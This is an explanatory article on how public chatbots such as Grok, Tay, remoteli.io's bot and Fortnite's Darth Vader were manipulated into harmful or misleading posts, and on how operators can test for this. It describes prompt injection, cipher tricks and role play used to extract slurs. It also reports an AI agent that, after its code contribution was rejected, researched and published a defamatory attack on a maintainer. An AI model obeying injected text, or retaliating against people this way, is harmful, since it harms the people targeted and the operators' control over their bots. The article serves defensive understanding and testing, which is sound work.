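# Public chatbots manipulated into harmful or misleading posts, and how to test for it

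## How a public chatbot produces a reply, and who can steer it

A public chatbot is a program built on a language model whose replies other people can see as soon as it produces them. Public chatbots reply on social networks, in live streams and inside games. A language model is software that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, one word or part of a word at a time. A chatbot's operator is the company or person who runs it and in whose name it posts. Much of the evidence about public chatbots concerns Grok, which the company xAI runs on the social network X.

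Strangers have repeatedly got public chatbots to post slurs, propaganda, falsehoods and scam links. Many of these posts, but not all, result from manipulation, meaning input written to make a chatbot produce what its operator did not want. Following a single reply from the request to the published post makes the other causes easier to see.

### The steps of a reply

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of the requests were replies inside an existing thread. For example, one user might post on X that the harbour bridge in their town will close for a year, and another might reply, tagging @grok to ask whether this is true. The bot therefore usually has to process text from at least two people, one of whom may never have asked it anything.

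Tagging Grok does not guarantee a reply. *Grok in the Wild* (2026) reports that Grok replied to about 62% of calls. When it does reply, ordinary software first gathers the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before every conversation. The software then adds the thread, the user's question, sometimes a few facts about the user, and any pages from a search. X says on its help page that Grok can decide whether to search the web and public X posts, and that X may share a user's profile, posts and interests with xAI to personalise the answers.

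An operator's instructions and a stranger's words can sit very close together in a chatbot's context. xAI publishes prompts for the @grok bot on GitHub. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025) reproduces the May 2025 version, which is a template with two blanks. It opens with a statement that the model is Grok and is replying to a user on X. Next come a blank for the user's query, a blank for an analysis of the post, and a list of instructions, including a 750-character limit and an order to treat the analysis as a first-pass internet search. When the software fills in the blanks, it places a stranger's words between two passages written by xAI. The company last updated its public collection in November 2025, so the template now in use may differ.

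The model then writes its reply. Bobek and colleagues measured a median of 2.68 minutes between request and answer. A human editor could hardly read every reply at that pace, so any check before publication has to be automatic. One such check is an output filter, a separate program that can block a reply before the bot posts it. If the operator has no filter, or the filter doesn't block the reply, the software publishes it from the bot's account.

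| Text | Who supplies it | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's staff | The whole wording, as long as nobody changes it without review |
| User's question | Anyone who may call the bot | Who may call it, and how long a question can be |
| Earlier posts in the thread | Anyone, including people who never called the bot | Whether the software includes them, and how many |
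| User's name and profile | The user | Whether the software includes them, and where |
| Retrieved posts and pages | Anyone who can publish online | Whether the bot searches, and on which sites |
| Reply | The model | The choice of model, its instructions and the filter |

The operator fully controls only the system prompt, and even there outside text can get in. In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* (2024), the security researcher Johann Rehberger noted that xAI had added the user's name, handle and region to Grok's system prompt. He was concerned that planted text could now target particular users. X users also choose their own display names, so the software was copying text that any user could write into the operator's part of the context. Rehberger's demonstrations did not use a display name to give the model instructions, so this attack is possible but unproven. *When Context Gets Root*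 (2026) describes a similar design fault in other software, where the program around the model rebuilds outside text at a higher level of authority, so the attacker does not need to confuse the model.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between orders and reading matter

Older technologies had a version of this problem and solved it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that a new standard fixed this weakness in the 1980s by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. The fix is to send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the data can never run as a command.

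Nobody has found the equivalent for language models. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model doesn't separate instructions from data; it predicts what comes next in a single stretch of text. A system prompt works because, in the text the model learned from, orders are often followed by compliance, and an order in somebody's post can work for the same reason.

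Developers label the parts of the context, for instance as system, user or tool (text returned by a search or another program). However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) showed that current models still misidentify who said what. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats labels, separators and written warnings as good engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

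David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix, and advises operators to limit what a successful attack can do. This is easier with an assistant that sends email, because the operator can remove the email tool, than with a public chatbot, whose only tool may be the ability to post.

### Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is manipulation in which the model treats outside text as an instruction that replaces or adds to the operator's. For example, a library might instruct its bot to give opening hours in plain sentences. A user then asks about Sunday and adds that all answers must rhyme from now on, and the bot answers in verse. In 2022, Twitter users steered the remoteli.io bot, which promoted remote work, in much the same way.

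Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through material the chatbot reads, such as a web page or another person's post. Rehberger gave a harmless demonstration with Grok. When asked to summarise another user's post that contained instructions, Grok printed the words and emoji the post called for instead of a summary. The request itself was ordinary, so reading the request alone will not reveal this kind of attack. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (Ars Technica, August 2026) reported that prompt injection still worked against Grok.

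A jailbreak gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a model that has learned not to swear may refuse a request for a rude word, then supply one when the user asks for a scene with a bad-tempered sailor. The request for a scene doesn't override the operator's instructions, which may never have mentioned swearing. The library's rhymes, by contrast, broke no safety rule. Many serious attacks both override the operator's instructions and get around the model's safety training.

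### What safety training and output filters can do

Safety training takes place before the chatbot goes into service. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. To address the missing boundary, OpenAI also trains its models to put system instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. OpenAI reports that training on conflicts between these levels made models better at following safety instructions in the system prompt and resisting injections in tool results.

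Training of this kind changes how likely a bad reply is but doesn't make one impossible, and the attacks that succeed can be simple. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) examined what preceded Grok's toxic replies on X and found two main patterns. Users either asked the bot to play a character or wrote to it in aggressive slang, and it replied in the same style.

An output filter checks the finished reply, so it doesn't matter how clever the request was. But a reply can look innocent on its own, and Migliarini and colleagues point out that standard classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as insult or threat) struggle with sarcasm and provocation. A filter can read the thread as well, but that exposes it to the attacker's text, and if it is itself a language model, it is missing the same boundary as the chatbot. Filtering the input for known attack phrases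 is weaker still because, as David C notes, there are endless ways to reword an attack. Researchers have measured in controlled trials how much filters stop.

Stricter training and stricter filters both lead to over-refusal, where a bot refuses harmless requests because they look like harmful ones. For example, a bot that declines every question about a war is protected from some attacks, but it can't tell people what happened in the war that morning.

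An operator can test its safeguards by red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and try to cause failures. A grader, which may be a person, a classifier or a language model, decides whether each reply counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that produce the forbidden output. This rate depends heavily on whether the tester sends a fixed list of attacks or acts as an adaptive attacker, who sees what failed and changes the next attempt. Real users on a social network can keep adapting their attacks in the same way.

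### Harmful output and misleading output

Harmful output is text or images that hurt people through what they express or enable, such as hate speech, threats or sexual images of real people. Misleading output is a false or deceptive statement that readers may believe because it came from the chatbot. If Grok insults the person who asked about the bridge, the reply is mildly harmful but not misleading. If it politely says the bridge is closing when it isn't, the reply is misleading but contains no words that an abuse filter would catch. A false accusation against a named person is both harmful and misleading.

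Harmful and misleading replies need different checks. A grader can usually recognise a slur from the reply and the thread. To recognise a false statement about a bridge, the grader has to know about the bridge, including its state on the day of the reply.

### Four causes of a bad post

Harmful or misleading chatbot posts have four separate causes, which need different fixes. News reports often say that the chatbot "went rogue" or that somebody tricked it, whatever the cause.

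Manipulation by users comes through the request or the thread. The character play that Migliarini and colleagues describe belongs here.

Planted sources are pages or posts put online for a chatbot to find and repeat. A bot can also pick up bad material that nobody planted. In July 2025 xAI said that its model Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler"; the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the explanation. The error came from what the bot read, but a meme that spreads as a joke is not evidence that anyone tried to mislead the bot.

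The operator or its staff can steer a chatbot by changing its prompt. On May 14, 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics, and Grok started talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, in a statement that appears in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review, and that xAI promised a round-the-clock team to watch for answers its automated systems miss. Some outside evidence supports the company's account. The News Minute's *Grok’s ‘white genocide’ responses show how generative AI can be weaponized*, written by computer scientists, reports that independent researchers got similar replies by putting instructions of that kind in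 front of ordinary questions.

A chatbot can post false information without anyone manipulating it. X warns that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information". Bobek and colleagues cite earlier research in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time. The disagreements cannot all be counted as model errors, because some may come from poor sources or from claims that are hard to settle.

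A short test separates most cases. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, each step needs several tries.

1. Read the request and the whole thread. If they ask for the bad content, or already contain its tone or its claim, suspect manipulation by users.
2. Ask the same question in neutral words, in a new thread and from another account. If the bad answer disappears, the cause probably lay in the thread or in the user's details.
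3. If the answer stays bad, look at the pages and posts that the bot retrieved. If the claim is there, the source is at fault, and its author and date may show whether somebody planted it.
4. Ask about unrelated subjects. If the same theme keeps turning up, as it did under the baseball question, suspect a change by the operator or its staff.
5. If none of this turns anything up, model error is the likeliest explanation.

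A bad reply can also have more than one cause. In a July 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI blamed its own instructions for making Grok follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread. By that account, the operator and the users each contributed to the result. Outsiders could not easily check this because, as Willison found, a sentence that xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts. An operator can check much more easily if it follows David C's advice to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. With the full input logged, it can rerun the text that led to the bad reply, removing one part at a time to see when the bad answer stops.

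## Reported cases: from Tay to company chatbots

Automated company accounts published strangers' hateful text before language models were common. In November 2014 the New England Patriots, an American football team, apologised after someone tricked the team's Twitter bot into posting a racial slur. Early bots like this one mostly copied what people sent them, while later bots composed their own replies, and users found they could give those later bots new instructions.

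### Bots that repeated or learned

Coca-Cola launched its "Make it Happy" campaign with a Super Bowl advertisement in February 2015. When people replied to negative tweets with a hashtag, a program turned the text of those tweets into a cheerful picture, such as a palm tree in sunglasses, and posted it from the company's account. The news site Gawker tested what the program would accept. According to The Guardian's *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf* (2015), Adam Pash of Gawker built a bot that tweeted Hitler's book line by line and linked to each line with the hashtag. Coca-Cola's account published Hitler's sentences in the shape of bananas and cats for a couple of hours on a Tuesday morning, then stopped responding. By Wednesday, about three days after the advertisement, the company had suspended the campaign.

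One of the lines described only how conscientiously Hitler's father had worked as a civil servant. A filter for abusive words would have let it through, because the sentence is offensive only to a reader who knows where it comes from.

Reports differ on how the stunt began. The Guardian wrote that Gawker noticed a white nationalist slogan that Coca-Cola's account had already turned into a picture of a dog. MediaPost's *Coke Suspends Automated Campaign After Being Tricked Into Tweeting From 'Mein Kampf'* reported that Gawker had sent the slogan itself. Gawker settled the question in *Make Hitler happy*, where it admitted asking for the picture. Opinions also differ on whether the campaign failed. JTA, a Jewish news agency, argued that Gawker hadn't taken the time to understand the idea, which was to turn hateful tweets into cute pictures. Coca-Cola similarly called Gawker's bot an example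 of the negativity the company wanted to address. But the hateful words were still legible in the pictures posted under Coca-Cola's name.

Microsoft's Tay could copy text too, but it also composed replies. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on March 23, 2016, to chat in the style of a 19-year-old American woman. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* explains that the company built Tay's language ability from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. Tay had some filters for vulgarity and gave canned answers on a few sensitive topics.

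Users soon discovered a command that made Tay repeat whatever they typed next. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows one user asking for an antisemitic remark, being refused, and then getting it with the repeat command. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and caption it, and people sent it pictures of Hitler. Members of the message boards 4chan and 8chan joined in. Tay posted racist and sexist abuse and denied the Holocaust. After about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, Microsoft took it offline and deleted many of the posts. A week later the company put Tay back online by accident during a test. It posted about drugs and then repeated one sentence several times a second until Microsoft removed it again.

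The evidence that Tay learned hatred from the internet in a day is thinner than the popular story suggests. On the day Microsoft withdrew the bot, Walker (2016), writing in the magazine *Reason*, distinguished two explanations for its posts: the repeat command, which he called a poorly conceived piece of programming, and Tay's ability to learn from conversations. A report carried by Zeus News, whose writer searched through Tay's tweets, found that many of the nastiest ones simply copied users, which requires no learning.

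Some of the offensive posts were not copies. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. That reply could have come from what users had taught Tay that day, from the data Microsoft used before launch, or from a stock phrase that happened to fit a yes-or-no question. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay absorbed users' abusive language as part of its learning, citing a Microsoft researcher's pre-launch remark that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. That remark describes what the company intended, but doesn't show what happened inside the program over those 16 hours.

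Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. The company first said, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and that it was making adjustments. A spokesperson then told the trade publication eWeek that users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). On March 25 the head of Microsoft Research, Peter Lee, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft declined to tell BuzzFeed News how Tay worked, calling the technology "part of the special sauce". Repetition accounts for many of the worst posts, but the share that came from learning is therefore unknown.

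Microsoft programmed Tay's successor, Zo, to avoid politics and religion, but it did not always do so. Zo launched on messaging apps in December 2016 and, like Tay, was aimed at a young audience. In July 2017 a reporter for BuzzFeed News chatted with it and made no visible attempt to provoke it. According to Neowin, a technology news site, when the reporter mentioned the politician Sarah Palin, Zo replied that it didn't discuss politics. The reporter then asked about healthcare, and Zo said in its fourth message that the Quran was "very violent". When the reporter sent only the name of Osama bin Laden, Zo offered an opinion on the intelligence work behind his capture.

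Microsoft said that it had acted to prevent such replies, that they were rare and that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. It kept the bot running until retiring it in stages during 2019. The company had drawn Zo's personality from public conversations and some private chats, which may be where the remark came from, but Microsoft never published a cause. Critics also complained that Zo was too restrictive. It refused to discuss the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, even when the mention was neutral, but would talk about Christianity. A topic ban of this kind catches the words on its list. It blocked harmless questions about the Quran but did not stop Zo from bringing up the Quran itself when a user asked about healthcare.

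### Bots given new instructions

By 2022 anyone could build a bot on a general-purpose language model by writing a few sentences of instructions. The recruitment site remoteli.io built one this way with OpenAI's GPT-3 to promote remote work on Twitter. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, dates the bot's release to September 15 and notes that it replied automatically to any mention of remote work. That same day, users began adding their own instructions to their tweets.

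The bot followed them. It posted nonsense words on request and revealed its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude to remote work and to write as "we". Gizmodo reported that users also got it to claim responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. When a user asked for a threat against the president, the bot wrote that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The operator's instructions were still affecting the reply, since it speaks as "we" and promotes remote work.

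Hundreds of people tried the trick, and the bot went offline late that day, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). The article includes no explanation from the company. The cause is little disputed, because the users' instructions were public tweets that anyone could compare with the bot's replies.

There is more disagreement about who discovered the technique. The data scientist Riley Goodside made it widely known on September 11, 2022, with examples in which GPT-3 abandoned a translation task because the text to be translated contained a conflicting instruction. Willison, who did not claim to have found the flaw, proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day, by analogy with SQL injection. But the security start-up Preamble had published a paper on the problem days earlier. In a comment under a post by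 Schneier (2022), Jon Cefalu of Preamble wrote that he had found the flaw on May 3 and reported it privately the same day. For operators, it matters more that remoteli.io's users were exploiting the flaw only four days after Goodside's examples appeared.

### Private help chats that became public

Willison told Ars Technica that prompt injection probably matters little when only the person using a tool sees the output, although that person might embarrass the company by sharing a screenshot. Users soon embarrassed two companies this way.

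In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, had a chatbot on its website to answer shoppers' questions, supplied by the software firm Fullpath and built on ChatGPT. Chris White, a musician and software engineer who was looking at cars, saw the ChatGPT label and asked the bot to write some computer code, which it did. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that White's screenshots spread from the social network Mastodon to X and brought other people to the site to play with the bot. One of them got it to agree to sell a car for one dollar.

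Fullpath learned of this the day after White's chat, when an automated alert reported unusual traffic, and quickly shut the bot down on that dealer's site. The company had been selling such chatbots for about six months, and its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers used them. Business Insider noted that the one-dollar offer wasn't legally binding, though in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay compensation for wrong information from its chatbot.

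The screenshots were hard to check. Reporters at The Autopian, a car magazine, tested Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the first posts and found that they refused questions unrelated to cars. The reporters couldn't confirm that the bots had ever answered freely, so they wrote about the one-dollar sale on the assumption that the screenshots were authentic. Their failure to reproduce the exchanges doesn't count against the story, because Fullpath had been changing its software in the meantime. Fullpath's reaction is better evidence, because Horwitz recognised the bot as his company's and never called the exchanges fake.

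The parcel firm DPD had similar trouble in January 2024. Its online chat combined human staff with an AI element it had used for years. When the bot couldn't help Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, find a missing parcel, he began to test it. He asked it to criticise DPD and recommend better firms. It called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world and wrote poems on the theme. Fortune (2024) reports that the bot said it wasn't allowed to swear, then swore when Beauchamp asked it to. One of his posts about it got 800,000 views in 24 hours, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*, and The Independent's *Delivery firm’s AI chatbot swears at customer and criticises company* later reported more than a million views of his screenshots.

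DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI element. If so, the faulty version ran for about a day. The statement doesn't mention that Beauchamp had asked for the poem and the swearing, which he openly described. Both the update and his requests may have contributed, since the update might have removed a restriction that had previously stopped such requests. However, the bot mentioned a rule against swearing, which it would have had less reason to do if the update had deleted that rule. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of its own rules can come from general training or be invented. DPD didn't publish the instructions from before and after the update, which would have shown whether a restriction had been removed.

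Both exchanges embarrassed the company but injured no one. In each case, the user got the result just by asking, which took no technical skill.

### A voice character in a live game

An operator has less time to intervene in a game than on a website, because other players hear the reply as the character speaks it. On May 16, 2025, Epic Games added Darth Vader, the *Star Wars* villain, to its online game *Fortnite* as a character that players could talk to. He answered voice and text from nearby players. A Google Gemini model generated the words, and ElevenLabs provided a synthetic version of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice. Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, said that Epic had consulted closely with Jones's family, who supported the project.

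Players got Fortnite's AI Darth Vader to swear within hours. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes a clip in which a player swore at the character first and he swore back. Migliarini and colleagues later found that copying a user's tone was also one of the patterns in Grok's toxic replies. In another clip, the character appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Players shared the recordings on social media, where they reached many more people than those in the match.

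Epic kept the character in the game and changed his software. In a statement quoted in GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, the company said it had pushed a fix within 30 minutes of the swearing and that "this shouldn't happen again". PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* records the announcement at 11:19 that morning, Eastern time. Epic then addressed the slur as well. In a reply included in PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025), it said the character had been responding to the subject the player raised, and that it had fixed this response too.

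It is unclear how well the fixes worked. Insider Gaming reported that Epic quickly corrected each slip but that players kept finding ways around the character's rules. Each of Epic's statements concerned a particular clip, and a fix made in half an hour probably covers only the wording in that clip and close variants. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also filed a complaint against Epic and the company Llama Productions, but over the use of AI to voice the character.

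### Cases where nobody showed manipulation

An AI system can produce offensive content without outside manipulation, even if the result looks like the work of pranksters. *Nothing, Forever* was an endless animated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, with dialogue from a language model. The studio Mismatch Media streamed it on the video site Twitch. In February 2023, about two months into the run, the main character made transphobic remarks during a stand-up routine, and Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days. Mismatch Media said that its usual OpenAI model had been failing and that it had switched to a less capable one to keep the show on air. If so, the operator's hurried change of model caused the remarks, and the lesson is to test the backup model as well as the main one.

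In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a series of actions, such as writing code and posting online, with little or no supervision. This one used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Its owner wanted it to find and fix errors in scientific software. Shambaugh had rejected a change it submitted to matplotlib because the project requires a human to take part in any new contribution.

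The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writes that the agent had researched his past work and personal information and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post.

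The owner came forward anonymously after leaving the agent running for six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner described the project as a "social experiment". The owner said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before publication, and that they usually guided the agent with replies of five to ten words. They had told it to blog often and to answer comments on its work without asking first. They also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. Shambaugh saw no sign of a jailbreak in the file.

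The agent could edit this file, and the owner said they didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared, so either may have written them. Shambaugh noticed that several lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes, while others read like AI text.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an AI. He was the target of the attack, but he published his evidence. The strongest evidence is his record of the agent's activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours at regular intervals, and it published the attack eight hours in. That pattern fits a program running by itself, but it doesn't rule out a short message from the owner at the critical moment. Willison (2026) thought that an OpenClaw agent might well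 do this alone, but that an owner could also trivially prompt it to do so. 404 Media was more sceptical of such stories in general, because much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had turned out to come from humans.

If the agent acted without direction, its owner had let it publish with nobody checking the posts. If the owner directed or approved the attack, the owner caused it. In either case, the attack could have happened without a stranger manipulating the agent.

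### What a case report can establish

A single confirmed case proves that a failure is possible. When the users' messages are public, as they were with remoteli.io, the case can also show how users caused the failure. An operator can then try the same method on its own bot before somebody else does.

Case reports can't show how often manipulation succeeds, because they almost never count the attempts that failed. The Chevrolet story is a rare exception in that it includes some information about failed attempts. Horwitz told Business Insider that people had worked on the bot for hours and that the logs held far more failed attempts than successful ones. He had an interest in saying so, but the reporter read some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often rejected silly requests and steered the conversation back to cars. Nobody published the numbers, however. Microsoft likewise called Zo's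 offensive replies rare without giving a figure.

Suppose one chatbot fails on one in ten manipulation attempts and another on one in ten thousand. In ten thousand attempts on each, the first will fail about a thousand times and the second about once. Either can produce a screenshot that a million people see, and the news report would look much the same.

The reports are also a biased selection. People share what is funny or shocking, so slurs, swearing and the offer of a one-dollar car are over-represented. People are less likely to share a plausible wrong answer about a medicine or an election, and they may never find out that it was wrong. Misleading output is therefore probably much more common than these cases suggest. A lack of reports also doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had run bots similar to Tay in China and Japan without comparable trouble.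 Those bots may have been better protected, or their users may not have attacked them.

Later accounts of an incident can also introduce errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. Its *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) attributes the swearing to the software update, although the only evidence for this was DPD's own statement. Anyone who counts causes in such a database will partly be counting companies' explanations. Ars Technica withdrew an article about the MJ Rathbun case and admitted that it contained quotations fabricated by AI. Shambaugh had spotted them because they were attributed to him.

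No one seems to have a complete list of recent cases. On November 14, 2026, the social scientist J. Nathan Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's account and asked whether anybody was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. He expected deliberate and unintended harassment by agents to become more common.

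## Grok's hateful posts on X in 2025

In July 2025, xAI publicly blamed three lines in Grok's instructions for a day of antisemitic posts. Operators rarely publish this kind of explanation, and xAI had also been publishing Grok's prompts since May. This makes Grok the best-documented case of hateful text from a public chatbot, although xAI left out several facts that an outsider would need to check its account.

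### Slurs in spring 2025

In early March 2025, X began letting users tag Grok in a post and get an automatic public reply. About a week later, Grok started posting a racial slur against Black people. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Can't Stop Tweeting Out the N-Word* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes two ways users got it to do this.

Grok had apparently learned to condemn the slur but not to leave it out of its replies. Some users asked about a harmless word that resembles the slur. When one asked whether a place name was offensive, Grok correctly answered that it wasn't, then added that a mispronunciation could be confused with the slur, which it spelled out. Another reply opened with the slur in quotation marks, then said that the word was highly offensive and that Grok wouldn't use it.

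Other users wrote a message in a simple cipher that swaps each letter for another, and asked Grok to decode it. A filter that checks requests would not flag the scrambled letters, but Grok's reply spelled out the slur, which even a basic output filter could have caught. Grok was still posting the word on March 30, more than two weeks after it started, so xAI probably had no such filter, or had one that let quoted words through. A list of banned words wouldn't have been enough to catch every harmful post. One user had Grok decode a message that contained no slurs but tagged Donald Trump and urged a nuclear strike on India.

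Users deliberately caused most of these posts, since they chose both the slur and the trick. But on March 30, someone asked whether anybody on X was allowed to use the word, and Grok spelled it out again while explaining the rules. A person sincerely asking about the policy could have received the same answer.

### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

Grok's prompt had already caused trouble in February 2025, when users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and had it show its reasoning. They found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Trump or Elon Musk, who owns xAI, of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that Musk wasn't involved. In a post preserved in Willison's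 *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Babuschkin also wrote that the employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation.

Three months later, xAI again blamed an unapproved change, this time for Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 14. Grok brought up the supposed killing campaign against white South Africans in replies about baseball and, according to The News Minute, the health programme Medicaid, the streaming service HBO Max and the new pope. Czopek found no evidence that South Africa had sponsored or organised killings of white farmers. The questions were ordinary, and nobody has shown that users manipulated the bot, so users probably contributed almost nothing to this incident.

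xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring and stricter review of prompt changes. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok", according to a statement quoted by IT-Online. The company didn't disclose who had made the May change or what the altered prompt contained. When users asked Grok, it replied that its prompt had told it to accept the "white genocide" story as real and to include it even in unrelated answers. This would explain the replies, but *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok's account is not reliable.

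In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI hadn't clarified whether the May 14 change was responsible. The reply could have come from that change, the user's wording or the model's training, and the published prompts don't show which.

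### Sixteen hours in July 2025

In the weeks before the July posts, Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He was annoyed, for example, when Grok correctly said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, describes two instructions that the company added to the public system prompt that weekend. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and it was not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated".

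A separate update followed at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7. xAI later said this update had brought back a set of old instructions.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic comments in several threads. One began with a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok replied that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in anti-white activism, and it used a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. In a related thread, Grok claimed that the woman in a screenshot owned a particular X account and was celebrating the deaths. NPR found what appeared to be the source video on TikTok, posted in 2021, four years before the flood. The X account seemed unrelated to her.

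Far-right users noticed Grok's posts, and Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network known for extremist content, wrote that incredible things were happening. Under Torba's post, someone asked Grok which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler. When a user asked why, it described rounding people up and putting them in camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

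One user directly asked Grok for a plan to break into the home of the political commentator Will Stancil, and Grok supplied one that included sexual assault. TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk* reports that Stancil considered legal action. Grok also posted insults in other languages, and a Turkish court restricted access to some of its content.

The update was live for 16 hours, according to xAI, so it ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time (3 p.m. Pacific). That matches Czopek's timeline, in which a post from Grok's account at around 6 p.m. Eastern called the earlier posts an error "from an earlier model iteration". An hour later the account announced that xAI was removing inappropriate posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Grok stopped replying in text and produced only images for a while, then stopped producing images too.

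xAI also said that it had noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. If that means morning in California, Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew. The monitoring promised in May may have helped staff notice the problem, but it didn't lead them to switch the bot off quickly.

xAI apologised late on Friday, July 11, in a series of posts that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The company blamed "deprecated code", meaning code it had meant to stop using. It said it had removed this code and reorganised the whole system, and that it would publish the new prompt. After Grok returned, trolls asked for "MechaHitler" back, and the bot replied that the persona had been a bug. Those replies are a good sign, but a few refusals of crude requests can't show how the new version would handle a patient attacker.

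### How xAI traced the behaviour to three lines

xAI found the responsible instructions by ablation, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see which of them cause a behaviour. For a prompt, an engineer collects requests that led to bad replies and runs them again with the full instructions. The engineer then deletes one line, repeats the same requests and counts the bad replies. If the number falls sharply, that line contributed. Each request needs many runs.

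Prompt lines can also cause bad replies in combination. Suppose one line encourages a bot to be rude and another tells it to copy the user. Removing either line may stop most of the bad replies, even though neither would have caused many alone. A careful ablation therefore tests combinations of lines as well as single lines.

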